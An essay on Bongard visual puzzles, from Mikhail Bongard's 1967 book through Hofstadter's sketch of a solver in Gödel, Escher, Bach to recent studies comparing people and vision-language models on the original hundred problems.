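# Bongard problems in Douglas Hofstadter's Gödel, Escher, Bach

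## What Bongard problems are and how the book made them known

A Bongard problem (BP) is a puzzle made of twelve small drawings, six on the left and six on the right. The solver has to find the rule that separates the two groups. The Soviet scientist Mikhail Bongard devised the first hundred for a book on pattern recognition published in Moscow in 1967. The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter presented a selection of them to general readers in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and sketched a program that might solve them.

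BP 6 in the standard numbering is among the easiest. Each of the six boxes on the left holds a triangle, and each of the six on the right holds a quadrilateral. The exact outlines vary within each group, so only the number of sides distinguishes the figures on the left from those on the right.

Foundalis (2006), in *Phaeaco*, a doctoral dissertation that Hofstadter supervised, defines the task as finding a statement that is true of every box on the left (Class I) and of no box on the right (Class II). By this definition, only the left side needs a description. The right side may have its own, as in BP 6, or may just contain pictures that don't fit the left-hand rule. Bongard's choice of six boxes per side was arbitrary. He kept the drawings flat, still and black-and-white because his computers could not handle anything more complex.

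Many statements, some of them absurd, will separate any twelve pictures into two groups. Although the rules don't say so, the solver is looking for the statement the designer had in mind, so a Bongard problem is partly about working out what another person was trying to show.

The original hundred go well beyond the naming of shapes. These are some of the solutions, following Foundalis:

| Problem | Class I (left) | Class II (right) |
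|---|---|---|
| BP 2 | large figures | small figures |
| BP 3 | outlined figures | filled figures |
| BP 31 | one curve | two curves |
| BP 45 | an outlined figure lies on top of a filled one | the filled figure lies on top |
| BP 56 | the figures in a box are all outlined or all filled | the box mixes the two |
| BP 69 | a tree with a dot at the tip of its trunk | a tree with a dot at the tip of a branch |
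| BP 71 | an object inside an object inside an object | an object inside an object |

Even the simple problems are tricky. In BP 2, a figure is large only in comparison with the figures on the other side. In BP 56, one left-hand box may contain only outlined figures and the next only filled ones, so a solver who compares the boxes feature by feature will miss what they share. The order of the problems matters too. BP 70, just before BP 71, shows stems with twigs. On the left the twigs do not branch again, and on the right they may. BP 71 has the same contrast between one level and two, with the sides swapped and entirely different pictures. Foundalis thinks Bongard deliberately introduced an idea in one problem and disguised it in a later one.

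### Bongard and his book

Bongard (1924–1971) took his degree in physics at Moscow University in the early 1950s, according to Foundalis in *Mikhail Moiseevich Bongard*, and from 1958 he used computers to study recognition, which he considered the foundation of mental processing. Two of his former colleagues, Elena Maksimova and Ilya Losev, wrote about him for his centenary in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант (2024). In their account, he wanted from the start to know how people think. He began with the retina because it is a simpler part of the brain, at the edge of the body, and he spent years on colour vision. He found that the retina does its one job superbly, but studying it taught him almost nothing about thought. He concluded that human thinking is distinctive because it can turn to almost any task, and that it can do so because it can learn.

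So he turned to programs that learn. By 1959 he had written "Arithmetic", which learned to sort tables of numbers by the arithmetical rule behind each table. He and his colleagues then worked on "Geometry", which dealt with pictures. Maksimova recalls that the group could use a computer at night, in fifteen-minute turns. The machine filled two floors of a mansion, and preparing for a turn could take two days.

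The 1967 book, whose Russian title means "The Problem of Recognition", set out the theory behind this work. Spartan Books published an English translation, *Pattern Recognition*, in 1970. Losev explains in Троицкий вариант that Bongard split learning to recognise things into two tasks. The first is to settle which rules are candidates, which means choosing a language in which to state them. The second is to pick the candidate that fits the examples. Bongard left the second task to statistics. He regarded the first as the real subject of the new field and described it as the search for an "adequate language".

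The hundred puzzles formed the book's appendix, and they show why he thought the first job was so hard. Terms for size are enough to solve BP 2 but don't help with BP 69. That puzzle can be solved with terms for trunks and branches, which are useless for nearly all the others.

He also had a target among the methods of his day. Linhares (2000), in *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems*, reports that Bongard thought the puzzles captured the core of the problem of perception and showed that the classical approaches to pattern recognition were bound to fail. One such approach treats each picture as a point in a space of very many dimensions, and looks for a flat surface with one class on either side of it. With puzzles like these there is no such surface, because the two classes run through each other like water through a sponge. The perceptron, the simple learning network that Frank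 Rosenblatt had proposed in 1958, failed in a similar way. (This applies to the single-layer networks of that period, not to everything that has since descended from them.)

By the end of the 1960s Bongard had lost interest in pattern recognition, which he no longer saw as the obstacle to studying thought. He had started a program called "Animal", which was meant to learn from rewards and punishments as it went along and eventually set its own tasks. He died in August 1971 on a mountaineering expedition in the Pamir-Alai, eight years before *Gödel, Escher, Bach* appeared.

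### Hofstadter's problems and chapter 19

Hofstadter came across the English translation while writing his own book. Foundalis reports that the main text impressed Hofstadter less than the appendix did, and Hofstadter's notes in the *Bibliography* to *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) support this. He marked Bongard's book with two asterisks, meaning a "prime motivator", as he did Gödel's 1931 paper, a collection of Escher's prints and *The Bach Reader*. But in his comment he gives only one sentence to the book's general subject before turning to the "magnificent collection of 100 'Bongard problems' (as I call them)".

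That aside in brackets is also the best evidence for where the name comes from. Hofstadter used the name as the title of his section on the puzzles, and it is still in use. He had already been using it for at least two years. Foundalis's *References for Bongard Problems and Related Topics* lists his unpublished 1977 manuscript "56 New Bongard Problems", whose puzzles are now numbered BP 101 to BP 156.

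They differ from most of Bongard's puzzles. In BP 121, for example, a horizontal line crosses each box, and a code relates the marks above the line to those below it. On the left side, a pair of V's stands for a circle, and a pair of upside-down V's for a triangle. A V followed by an upside-down V stands for a square, and the opposite order stands for a gap, which also counts as a symbol. A single mark left over at the end is ignored. On the right side, the two kinds of V swap roles. The two sides differ only in how one set of marks corresponds to the other, so no figure by itself shows which side its box belongs to.

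BP 108 is a gentler problem in which all twelve boxes show flowers. The petals taper outwards on the left and thicken outwards on the right. Much of the problem's charm is that this difference is easy to describe in terms of petals but quite hard to describe in terms of lines and angles.

Foundalis thought Hofstadter had extended the puzzles beyond plain pattern recognition to abstract relations and analogy. I think this was a difference of degree, since Bongard's own BP 70 and BP 71 already rely on a common idea that can't be found in any single shape.

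Some of the 56 are also very hard. Foundalis spent over an hour on a few without success, and he could not look up the answers because Hofstadter had never written them down. When Hofstadter was shown one of his own problems more than twenty years later, he had to solve it from scratch.

Hofstadter discusses the puzzles on pages 646 to 662 of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in chapter 19, "Artificial Intelligence: Prospects". He opens the chapter with "what if" thoughts, in which people imagine that things had gone a little differently, and asks which parts of a situation they readily change and which they leave alone. He then turns to the frames of Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. A frame is a stored outline of a familiar kind of situation, with slots for the details and a default value in each slot until something better replaces it. The Bongard problems follow as a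 small, clean setting in which a solver has to build descriptions and then revise them.

The book as a whole links Gödel's theorem to Escher's art and Bach's music, and uses all three to explore how a mind can arise from parts that have none. The theorem is that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. A review in The New York Review of Books described the book as "large, expensive, eclectic, beautifully designed and lucidly written", and it won the 1980 Pulitzer Prize for General Nonfiction.

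### Readers and researchers

Much of the later activity around the puzzles has been on the web. Foundalis put his pages online in December 1999, with Bongard's hundred problems, Hofstadter's 56 and 44 of his own. Readers sent in new problems and what he calls an "avalanche of answers", including solutions to the problems he had been unable to solve. *Index of Bongard Problems* now credits eleven designers, and the numbering has passed 390. The newer problems involve such things as knots, prime numbers and exponential growth, and BP 200 is itself about Bongard problems.

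Foundalis also sorts the collection by the concepts used in the solutions. He regards the table as an unplanned answer, from many people over many years, to the question of which visual concepts are basic and which people build from others.

Other collections include Joseph Insana's, whose introduction uses BP 4 (convex shapes against concave ones) as its example, and the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems. The encyclopedia attaches keywords to each entry, along with notes on doubtful cases, such as what exactly "big" means in BP 2. Puzzle columns in *Quanta Magazine* (2017) and the *Guardian* introduced the problems to readers who may never have read Hofstadter's book. The puzzles also influenced Zendo, a tabletop game in which players build arrangements of small pyramids and try to guess a secret rule. Each arrangement corresponds to one box in a Bongard problem.

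The evidence for how much *Gödel, Escher, Bach* did to make the problems known is testimony and citation, not measurement. Foundalis credits the book with bringing them to a wide Western audience, but he was Hofstadter's student and so not a neutral source. As a graduate student at Indiana University, he reached page 652 and found a diagram of linked concepts very close to one he had drawn himself. He took a class with Hofstadter and joined his research group in less than a year. Stories like this show that the book changed what some readers did, but not how many it reached in this way, or how many would have found the puzzles through the translation of Bongard's own book. The name is perhaps stronger evidence, since people who write about the puzzles use Hofstadter's term for them.

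Researchers were slower to respond. Linhares wrote in 2000 that they had "virtually ignored" the problems and that there were hardly any published studies. He says that Hofstadter gave up on building his program because the task was too big for the technology of the time, and that nobody then worked on the problems for about fifteen years. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano of the Japanese telephone company NTT made the next attempt. Their program, RF4, reportedly solved 41 of the hundred problems, though it worked from descriptions of the shapes that its users had typed in instead of from the pictures.

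Linhares called RF4 the only published attempt so far, overlooking work in Russian. Maksimov's *A System for Teaching the Classification of Geometric Patterns* (1975) described a system that looked for the rule separating the classes in very similar puzzles, given only a few samples of each class. Maksimov, who had worked with Bongard on "Geometry", required the system to find the same rule that people find, out of all the possible ones. An English translation did not appear until 2003, so it is not surprising that Linhares missed the work.

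Losev remembers the English edition of Bongard's book as fairly popular. That is compatible with what Linhares says, because people can read a textbook without taking up the puzzles at the back. Losev also says there was no real theoretical progress until the mid-1990s on the question Bongard cared about most, how to arrive at a suitable language for a new class of problems. When Linhares was writing, one new attempt at a program was under way, by Foundalis in Hofstadter's research group.

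## How Hofstadter's imagined program would solve them

Hofstadter did not build the program he describes in chapter 19. He gives no code or results, and he tells readers early on that he will pass over serious difficulties to get the main ideas across. His account is best read as a proposal about what a solver would need. In 1995 *Programming Paradigms*, a column in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, reported that his research group had still not produced a program for the visual puzzles. The columnist had seen the puzzles in Bloomington before the book came out, and had thought that even a small part of them would take "dissertation-scale effort".

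Linhares says that Hofstadter based the design on Hearsay II, a speech-understanding program that worked in both directions, from sounds up to words and from guesses about the words back down to the sounds. In *The Copycat Project* (1984), Hofstadter credits Hearsay II with some of the strategy of Jumbo, his later program that rearranged letters into plausible words. This supports Linhares's claim only indirectly, but the program sketched in chapter 19 also works in both directions.

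### From a picture to a description

The program would start with the raw image from a television camera. A preprocessing stage would pick out and name striking features, such as line segment, curve, horizontal, black, big and pointy. A second pass would look for elementary shapes, such as triangles, circles and indentations. These names would form a small vocabulary for that one problem. Hofstadter places the border between unconscious and conscious seeing at roughly this point, and most of his account covers what comes after it.

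The program would next try out descriptions of a few boxes, adding words for number and position. There are always too many possible descriptions to choose from. In BP 47, the left-hand boxes have a triangle inside a circle, and the right-hand boxes have a circle inside a triangle. One left-hand box also has a second triangle, outside the circle. Accurate descriptions of this box include "three shapes", "two triangles and a circle", and "one large shape and two small ones", but none of them helps. The program can discover this only by comparing the box with others.

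Hofstadter's answer is "tentativity". The program's early stages are fairly rigid, but its later stages treat every description as provisional and can restructure it at any time. They can also return to a more detailed level to find something an earlier description left out, much as a person looks back at the page.

### BP 49, step by step

In BP 49, every box has one large closed curve with tiny circles inside and outside it. The circles are closer together inside the curve in the boxes on the left, and outside the curve in the boxes on the right.

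The program first makes a template, a common format with slots, so that it can describe all the boxes in the same way and compare them easily. It then rebuilds the template twice:

| Slots in the template | What prompts this version |
|---|---|
| large closed curve; small circles | preprocessing finds both in every box |
| large closed curve; small circles in the interior; small circles in the exterior | the concept network links "closed curve" to "interior" and "exterior" |
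| large closed curve; three small circles in the interior; three small circles in the exterior | the sameness-detector finds "three" repeated |

The concept network is a web of concepts in which nearness suggests what to try next. Its links record which concepts are opposites, which are similar and which tend to occur together. "Closed curve" lies close to "interior" and "exterior", so a closed curve in the picture activates both, and the program makes a slot for each region and then inspects the regions. In the first box on the left, it finds a circular curve with three small circles inside and three outside. In the first box on the right, the curve is cigar-shaped, but the numbers inside and outside are the same.

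The sameness-detector, which Hofstadter calls "Sam", runs alongside the rest of the program and looks for repetition within and between descriptions. Here it keeps finding "three". A number that is the same on both sides can't be the rule, so the program moves it out of the slots and into the template, which frees the slots for other information.

The move also makes the neighbours of "three" in the concept network worth exploring. One of them is "triangle", so the program checks what sort of triangle each set of small circles makes. In one right-hand box, both sets make equilateral triangles. This turns out not to help solve the problem, but Hofstadter is quite pleased that the program tries it, because a person might well do the same.

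He leaves BP 49 there, without showing how the program would solve it. This is a gap, because the blind alley comes close to the answer. Three tightly packed circles make a small triangle, so comparing the triangles' sizes would nearly solve the problem. But the description "equilateral triangle" leaves out size, position and orientation, and nothing in the sketch explains why the program would bring back size rather than one of the other two.

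### Changing the description

Slippage is the replacement of one concept with a closely related one. It lets the program keep what was good in a failed guess instead of starting again. In BP 33, for example, the program might first guess that the shapes on the left are pointy and those on the right are smooth. That is wrong, but the program can replace "pointy" with "acute", which lies near it in the concept network, and the left-hand shapes do all have an acute angle.

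BP 85, BP 86 and BP 87 all involve counting lines, but what counts as one line changes each time. In BP 85 the program can count line segments, three on the left and five on the right. Hofstadter has it try the same idea on BP 86, because a method that has just worked is worth repeating. This gives the right numbers only if several segments joined end to end count as one, which he calls a "line train". Linhares points out that crossings cut a line into separate segments in BP 87 but not in BP 85. A line crossed by two others in BP 87 therefore counts as three segments. Hofstadter recommends that the program keep its old descriptions, with notes on what was good and bad about each, because a newer one may turn out to be worse.

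The boxes in BP 91 have so little in common that no template seems to fit them. One left-hand box shows a circle with three rectangular notches, and another shows three vertical lines standing on a horizontal one. Hofstadter suggests that the program take this variety as a clue that the rule is more abstract than the shapes. It should describe some boxes without a template and then describe those descriptions.

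The description of the second box contains the phrase "vertical line segment mounted on the horizontal line segment" three times. A description of that description would have a slot for repetition, filled with "three copies". The other left-hand boxes also yield three copies of something, and the right-hand boxes yield four. Sam can detect this even though the repeated things are all different. Hofstadter concedes that this method is elaborate for the problem, since slightly different descriptions might have revealed the three and the four directly, but he wants the program to have more than one way to reach an answer.

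The remaining techniques, which Hofstadter calls focusing and filtering, are ways of ignoring things. Focusing means looking at only part of a figure. In BP 55 that part is an indentation and the little circle next to it, and the rule depends on which side of the indentation the circle is on, as seen from inside the figure. Filtering means attending to one property and disregarding the rest. In BP 22 that property is size. The figures in each left-hand box are all about the same size, whatever their shape, while those in each right-hand box differ greatly in size. BP 58 needs both techniques, because the solver has to look only at the solid black quadrilaterals and consider only whether they are identical.

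The program could find out what to ignore by starting with the box on each side that has the fewest features. Hofstadter proposes this for BP 61, where a line divides a set of crosses equally on the left and unequally on the right. A practical advantage is that the program can count features before it has a template.

### Does a solver need more than one description?

In most of these examples, the program makes progress by re-representation, which means replacing one description with another that brings out different features. Saito and Nakano's program RF4 looks like evidence that a solver can do without this. It never revised the descriptions its users typed in, yet it reportedly solved its 41 problems in a few seconds each.

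According to Foundalis, RF4 searched through formulas of first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. It had five rules for combining formulas into new ones and five criteria for discarding those that looked unpromising. For BP 38, it found a formula under which a box belongs on the left if it contains a polygon and an oval and the polygon is larger.

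Foundalis (2003), in *Bongard Problems - Critique of RF4*, argues that the users faced a dilemma in describing the figures, because leaving out a feature already makes part of the solver's decision. For example, describing a triangle as an outlined polygon with three angles is enough for BP 6, which contrasts triangles with quadrilaterals, but it leaves out the triangle's size, which would matter in BP 2, and its position, which would matter in BP 8.

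Irregular shapes make this worse. In BP 29 the rule depends on how many small circles lie inside an outline and how many lie outside, so "closed curve" is an adequate description of the outline. In BP 20 each outline has a narrow neck between two bulges, and the rule depends on where two dots lie relative to the neck. A user who types in "two bulges" has already done the hard part for the program, while describing every short stretch of the curve avoids giving that help but produces a formula too long to handle.

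The dilemma is real, but it's hard to say how far RF4 benefited from it. Saito and Nakano didn't identify the 41 problems, and they gave no complete example, so Foundalis had to guess at the input for BP 6. Linhares says that users supplied coordinates, outlines, textures and other properties for the shapes, which would have been less of a hint than Foundalis supposes. Saito and Nakano's result still suggests that finding a rule can be quick once the pictures are described in suitable terms. Bongard had called the search for those terms the real subject, and RF4's users did that search themselves.

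Linhares goes further and argues that no program of this kind could solve all the problems, even with an automatic perception stage in place of the users. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A separate perception stage describes each box without looking at the others.
2. It must therefore give the same drawing the same description wherever the drawing appears.
3. The same drawing needs different descriptions in different problems.
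4. So perception can't be a separate stage, and a solver has to describe the boxes and compare them as part of one process.

There is good evidence for the third step. A figure that is one triangle in BP 6 turns up in BP 85 and BP 91 as three line segments that happen to meet. This also affects Hofstadter's method for BP 91. If the program describes that box as "a triangle", the description contains no repetition for Sam to find, so a description of the description is useful only if the program has already broken the triangle into lines.

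The second step is weaker. A perception stage could pass on a list of candidate descriptions for each drawing, such as "a triangle", "three line segments" and "an outlined figure". The list would be the same every time, and a later stage could choose from it by comparing the boxes. This would handle BP 6 and BP 85 without sending anything back to the perception stage.

Linhares anticipates something like this and replies that the information needed to describe a box may be in the other boxes. For the triangle, though, the other boxes are needed only to choose between descriptions, which the later stage does.

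His better reply is that the list could never be complete. Someone could always draw a problem in which the triangle has to be two pieces, or some other number, and no finite set of categories covers everything people put into these boxes. To illustrate this, he asks the reader to imagine describing BP 20 over the telephone before having solved it. This is a serious objection to any fixed list, but it applies equally to a program with a fixed vocabulary that perceives and compares at the same time. Hofstadter's program would have the same trouble unless its concept network could grow.

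Another objection to passing on many candidates is the amount of computation it would take. In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter warns that rival readings of a thing's parts multiply when they combine. A box with five parts and four readings of each would have 4⁵, or 1,024, possible descriptions, and the program would still have eleven other boxes to look at. This is a good reason to let context guide the search from the start, although it doesn't prove that a program has to. Hofstadter adds that people cannot hold several rival structures made from the same parts in mind at once, but that matters only if the program is supposed to think as people do.

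Some programs have made progress with more mechanical perception. Maksimov's, from the 1970s, started from pixels, unlike RF4. According to Foundalis, it made new pictures from each original, for example by tracing a figure's outline, filling it in or replacing it with the smallest dent-free shape that would enclose it. It then did the same to the results, and continued until it found a test that separated every picture on the left from every picture on the right. It re-represented the pictures by brute force, with no concept network to guide its choice of changes.

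Maksimov reported that it performed about as well as people on 48 puzzles designed for it. But the computer's memory was so small that an operator sometimes had to remove code that a given puzzle didn't need, and the choice of what to remove gave the program a hint. Some of the rules were also more natural for a machine than for a person, such as one about the perimeter of the dent-free shape.

Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, separated the stages more strictly. Their system extracts features from the images, translates them into a fixed visual vocabulary, and uses probabilities to choose among the rules the vocabulary can express. The rules it chose agreed well with Bongard's own answers, but it was far from solving all the problems.

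Linhares's argument therefore works against programs that give each drawing a single fixed description, as he believes RF4 did. It does not rule out adding a separate stage that supplies alternative descriptions. Hofstadter's sketch is something of a compromise, since it also begins with fairly rigid preprocessing, but it avoids the objection because its later stages can go back to the picture and look for different things. Nobody has shown that every solver must work this way, though finding a good description like this probably takes less computation than listing them all in advance.

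### What the sketch leaves open

Hofstadter doesn't explain how the program would invent concepts, which is the largest omission in his account. For BP 86, he allows that the program might already have "line train" in its network, close to "line segment", or that it might invent the idea, which he calls "a tricky proposition". In *Perception and Simulation During Concept Learning* (2023), Weitnauer, Goldstone and Ritter describe the ability to construct new descriptions as a key component of human creativity in solving problems. A program limited to the concepts its programmer supplied can re-represent a picture in many ways, but it will fail on any problem that requires a concept it lacks.

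Hofstadter also doesn't say how the program would know when to slip from one concept to another. He wants concepts that can bend without becoming meaningless, and he says the trick is to know when and how to bend them. This looks easy in BP 33 because he has picked out the one neighbour of "pointy" that works. In BP 49 the program makes the same kind of move, from "three" to "triangle", but it doesn't lead to a solution, and the program would have little basis for telling the two moves apart.

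By 1984, Hofstadter had a more definite proposal. In *The Copycat Project*, he suggests that a concept becomes a candidate for replacement when there is evidence against it, and that links in the network become easier to cross when the kind of relation they represent is active. These mechanisms are part of the Slipnet, the version of the concept network he designed for a later program.

Hofstadter says that the network would have to be very large, but he does not say who would set the distances between its concepts, such as how near "pointy" should be to "acute". These distances largely determine what the program tries next. A programmer who put "line train" beside "line segment" with BP 86 in mind would be giving the program much the same help that Foundalis suspects users give RF4.

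## Does solving them lie near the core of intelligence?

The concept network in Hofstadter's sketch would need knowledge that people, he thinks, get from their experience of the world in general. This is part of his case for taking the puzzles seriously. On pages 661 and 662 he places the ability to solve them "very close to the core of 'pure' intelligence", though he hedges by putting "pure" in quotation marks and adding "if there is such a thing".

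### Hofstadter's argument

His reasons come partly from those pages and partly from a summary later in chapter 19. They amount to four premises:

1. The puzzles call on all the main mechanisms that people use to represent knowledge.
2. The skill of solving them cannot be cut off from general experience.
3. Each problem has one correct answer.
4. The sense of simplicity that leads people to this answer may extend to other intelligent beings, even extraterrestrials.

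The first two premises make the skill general, because a solver would need most of the machinery of thought and a good deal of background knowledge. The other two would make it "pure", because they imply that the answers don't depend on the habits of one culture or species.

The second premise seems to conflict with the fourth. If the puzzles take experience to solve, then beings who live very differently from people should solve them differently. Hofstadter replies, roughly, that this experience is so general that beings elsewhere would have it too. BP 45 makes this plausible. Its drawings are flat, so nothing in them is really "on top" of anything else, and the solver has to know that a near object hides part of a farther one. Any creature that can see solid objects would learn that.

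The first premise is harder to assess. The mechanisms Hofstadter lists are largely the parts of his own imagined program. They include slippage, default expectations, descriptions of descriptions, and conceptual skeletons, which are the abstract structures that make two different things analogous. He chose the puzzles because they seemed to need such mechanisms, so his solutions are weak evidence that every solver must use them. RF4 solved problems with hardly any of these mechanisms, although its users helped.

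The premise also fits the collection as a whole better than it fits individual puzzles. A solver needs very little of this machinery for BP 3, which contrasts outlined figures with filled ones, but might need most of it for BP 91.

### Do people everywhere find the same answers?

Taken literally, the third premise is false, since many rules will separate any twelve pictures. Hofstadter must mean that one rule stands out as the simplest and that people recognise it when they see it. The question is then how widely people (and perhaps aliens) share this sense of simplicity, and some of Bongard's problems seem to depend on ideas that only some of them would share.

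Linhares gives two examples. In BP 52, the solver has to notice which way arrows point. People find this easy because they learn in infancy to follow arrows, but Linhares thinks it would be very hard for an alien who had never used the symbol. In BP 64, the ovals point towards crosses on the left side and towards small circles on the right. Most people find this difficult, but Linhares imagines a sonar operator on whose screen an oval means a submarine, a cross means a mine and a small circle means a whale. This person would immediately look along the submarine's path and find the answer.

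The sonar operator is only a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how much difference experience makes. The operator also reaches the same answer as everyone else, just sooner. Linhares accepts this; in his view, culture influences how people solve the problems but isn't essential, because geometry alone should be enough to solve a valid one. Even an arrow has a geometrical feature, the two short strokes at one end, that an alien could use without knowing what arrows mean. These cases support the second premise but do little to weaken the fourth.

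BP 100, a more awkward case, contrasts the letter A with the Cyrillic letter Б, each drawn in several styles. A solver who knew neither alphabet would have to find a geometrical property common to six different A's without having the concept of an A. When Foundalis gave the problem to American students, all those who reached it took the Б for an English "b". He counted their answers as correct. The students had separated the boxes properly while mistaking one of the letters, so people can agree on how to divide the boxes without agreeing on what they show.

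Foundalis also discusses two studies of people with little or no schooling. In 1931–32 the Russian psychologist Aleksandr Luria and his team showed geometrical figures to people in remote parts of Uzbekistan and Kirghizia and asked them to name the figures. The answers depended heavily on education. A group of 18 illiterate women used no geometrical names. They called a circle a moon, a watch or a bucket, and a triangle a *tumar*, an Uzbek amulet. Geometrical names made up about 15% of the answers from women on short preschool courses, 41% from collective-farm activists and 85% from women at a teachers' school.

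Luria then asked people to group the figures. A 19-year-old woman grouped two triangles as "valuable tumars", one gold and one silver, and three other figures as mirrors. She saw no other similarities. Her grouping is sensible, but no designer of a Bongard problem would have expected it.

Foundalis distrusts the study because it relied on conversation and because the Soviet authorities wanted evidence that peasants needed educating. Even if the study is sound, a woman who calls a triangle an amulet has still noticed its shape, so her choice of word doesn't show that she would fail to separate triangles from quadrilaterals in BP 6.

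The second study avoided most of this. In 2006 Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard and colleagues tested the Mundurukú, an indigenous people of the Amazon, including adults and children who had no schooling and no experience of maps or graphic symbols. Each item showed six figures, and participants pointed to the one that was "weird" or "ugly". In one item, five figures were trapezoids and the sixth was not. Mundurukú adults, Mundurukú children and American six-year-olds did about equally well, and American adults did better.

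This is the best evidence for the fourth premise as it applies to people. Finding the odd one out is quite like solving a Bongard problem, since the participant has to work out which property matters, and it doesn't require any special vocabulary. But the test covered basic geometry, and the American adults did better, which suggests that education helps even there. The test doesn't show that the Mundurukú would find the rule of BP 71 or BP 91. It also can't support the part of the premise about extraterrestrials, because all the participants were human.

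Foundalis's own experiment examined how difficult the problems are. He gave up to 105 of them to 31 students at Indiana University, aged 19 to 25, none of whom was studying mathematics, computer science or a physical science. For each problem, the student pressed a key to reveal the boxes and start a timer, pressed again to hide them, and then typed in a rule. The students had an hour and earned ten cents for each correct answer. Foundalis changed Bongard's order so that one problem would be less likely to give away the next, and he discarded the times for the first five as a warm-up.

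The students largely agreed on which problems were easy. All 31 solved both BP 1, in seven seconds on average, and BP 9, in about ten. Because the times varied fairly little, Foundalis concludes that some basic mental mechanisms must be at work in everyone who understands the task. This may be right, but the students all came from one university and had all learned geometry at school, and shared education would produce much the same pattern.

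BP 100 had the fastest average time, five seconds, but this average is biased toward faster students. The problem came last in the sequence, and only 14 students got to the end within the hour, so its average leaves out the 17 slower students included in the average for BP 1. The same bias probably affects BP 94, which surprised Foundalis by taking only eight seconds. It also came near the end, and only 15 students solved it.

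People did worse in a later test. Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, analysed the answers of 20 native English speakers, recruited online, to BP 2 to BP 100 in their original order. The best participant solved 68 of the 99. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) gives the average as about 47, and about 63 for the top five. Nearly every problem was solved by at least one person, so people could find the intended answers, but a typical participant missed about half of them.

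The participants had less than a minute per problem, which may explain many of the failures. The third premise could also be true despite this result if people who missed an answer would have accepted it once they saw it. The study counted only the rules participants wrote down themselves.

### Does the skill require general intelligence?

Even if everyone solved the puzzles the same way, it wouldn't follow that a program that solved them would be intelligent. Hofstadter made a similar inference about chess later in the same chapter, and it turned out to be wrong. He guessed that no program devoted only to chess could ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion,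 Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

People seem to use general intelligence to play chess, and it was a mistake to conclude from this that a machine would need it too. The first premise could lead to the same mistake about Bongard problems. People may well use all their main mechanisms of thought to solve them, but a machine might use other mechanisms.

Still, solving Bongard problems is more likely than playing chess to lie near the core of intelligence. A chess program starts with a complete list of the pieces and legal moves, but the solver of a Bongard problem has to decide what the parts of each drawing are.

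Bongard's hundred problems are a fixed set, so a programmer could in principle write a separate test for each one. That program would solve all hundred but would be useless on a new problem. If solving Bongard problems is near the core of intelligence, the relevant skill must be the ability to solve problems that neither the solver nor its designer has seen before.

The reverse question is whether an intelligent being must be able to solve Bongard problems. A person blind from birth can't solve a printed one and is no less intelligent for it. Hofstadter could fairly answer that the important skill is making and revising descriptions, and that pictures are just a convenient thing to describe. But then failing to solve a problem is weaker evidence of a lack of intelligence, because the solver may have trouble seeing the picture rather than thinking about it, a distinction that has turned out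 to matter a great deal for AI.

### AI models and Bongard's hundred

Vision-language models are large AI models that take both text and images as input. They are useful here because nobody built them for Bongard problems, and they already have a wide range of other abilities. The studies by Wüst and colleagues and Langenfeld and colleagues both tested such models on Bongard's original problems:

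| Solver | Problems solved | Study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25 of 100 | Wüst and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | Wüst and colleagues |
| o1 | 43 of 100 | Wüst and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44 of 99 | Langenfeld and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with added programs | 51 of 99 | Langenfeld and colleagues |
| People, on average | 47 of 99 | Wüst and colleagues |

Wüst and colleagues showed each model all twelve boxes in one image and asked it for a rule for each side. They ran every problem three times, used GPT-4o to mark the answers, and averaged the results. Langenfeld and colleagues used two human markers and accepted an answer only if both agreed it was right. The two sets of scores are therefore only roughly comparable.

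A model's score also depends on how researchers present the task. In *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2024) tested GPT-4o on drawn Bongard problems using several procedures, and its score ranged from 9 to 22.

People and models did well on different problems, which a total score doesn't show. O1 solved 16 problems that most human participants missed, but failed on 31 that most participants solved. It solved about 77% of the problems that depend on a concept such as convexity, compared with 54% for people. Every model solved less than a quarter of the spatial problems, while the best people solved more than 60%. No model ever solved BP 8, in which the figures are on the right of the box in Class I and on the left in Class II.

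Wüst and colleagues also tested parts of the skill separately. When they asked for a list of possible rules instead of one answer, o1 included the correct rule for 72 of the 100 problems. They then gave the models the correct rule for each side and asked which one each picture matched. This should be the easier part, but the best model sorted all twelve pictures correctly in only 30 problems.

Some of the errors were basic. In BP 16, which depends on the direction in which a spiral turns, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always answered "clockwise". In BP 55, the models' answers mostly followed the small circle's position in the box, not which side of the indentation it was on. Hofstadter's focusing is supposed to prevent that mistake. O1 solved 44 problems in at least two of its three attempts, but it also sorted the pictures and included the right rule in its list for only 14 of these.

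These results count against the idea that a correct answer shows a whole set of abilities working together. A model could often name a rule that it could not apply to the pictures. Wüst and colleagues suspect that the models inferred a likely rule from the set of pictures as a whole, without checking it against each box.

Langenfeld and colleagues added the missing check. Their system has the model propose twelve rules and then write short programs that test each rule on the pictures. The system also adjusts numerical thresholds, such as how long and thin a shape has to be to count as elongated in BP 11. If no program works well enough, the model judges the pictures by reasoning in words. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 44 to 51, just above the human average but well below the best participants.

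The prompts also contained the solutions to three other problems. For half of the candidate rules, these were the three immediately before, which is valuable help because of how Bongard ordered the problems. The system still failed on BP 75, in which a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc. The models could handle triangles and concavity in earlier problems, but the system never proposed a rule that combined them.

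The models may also have succeeded by remembering the solutions, which have been online with Bongard's problems for years. Wüst and colleagues accept that the models may have seen them in training. When Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the two sides, Claude's accuracy hardly changed (83.8%, against 83.5% before). But they did this only on a task in which the model already had the rule and had to classify pictures, so it doesn't test whether the model remembered the rule. The models are unlikely to have remembered every solution, since a model that did would have scored far more than 44.

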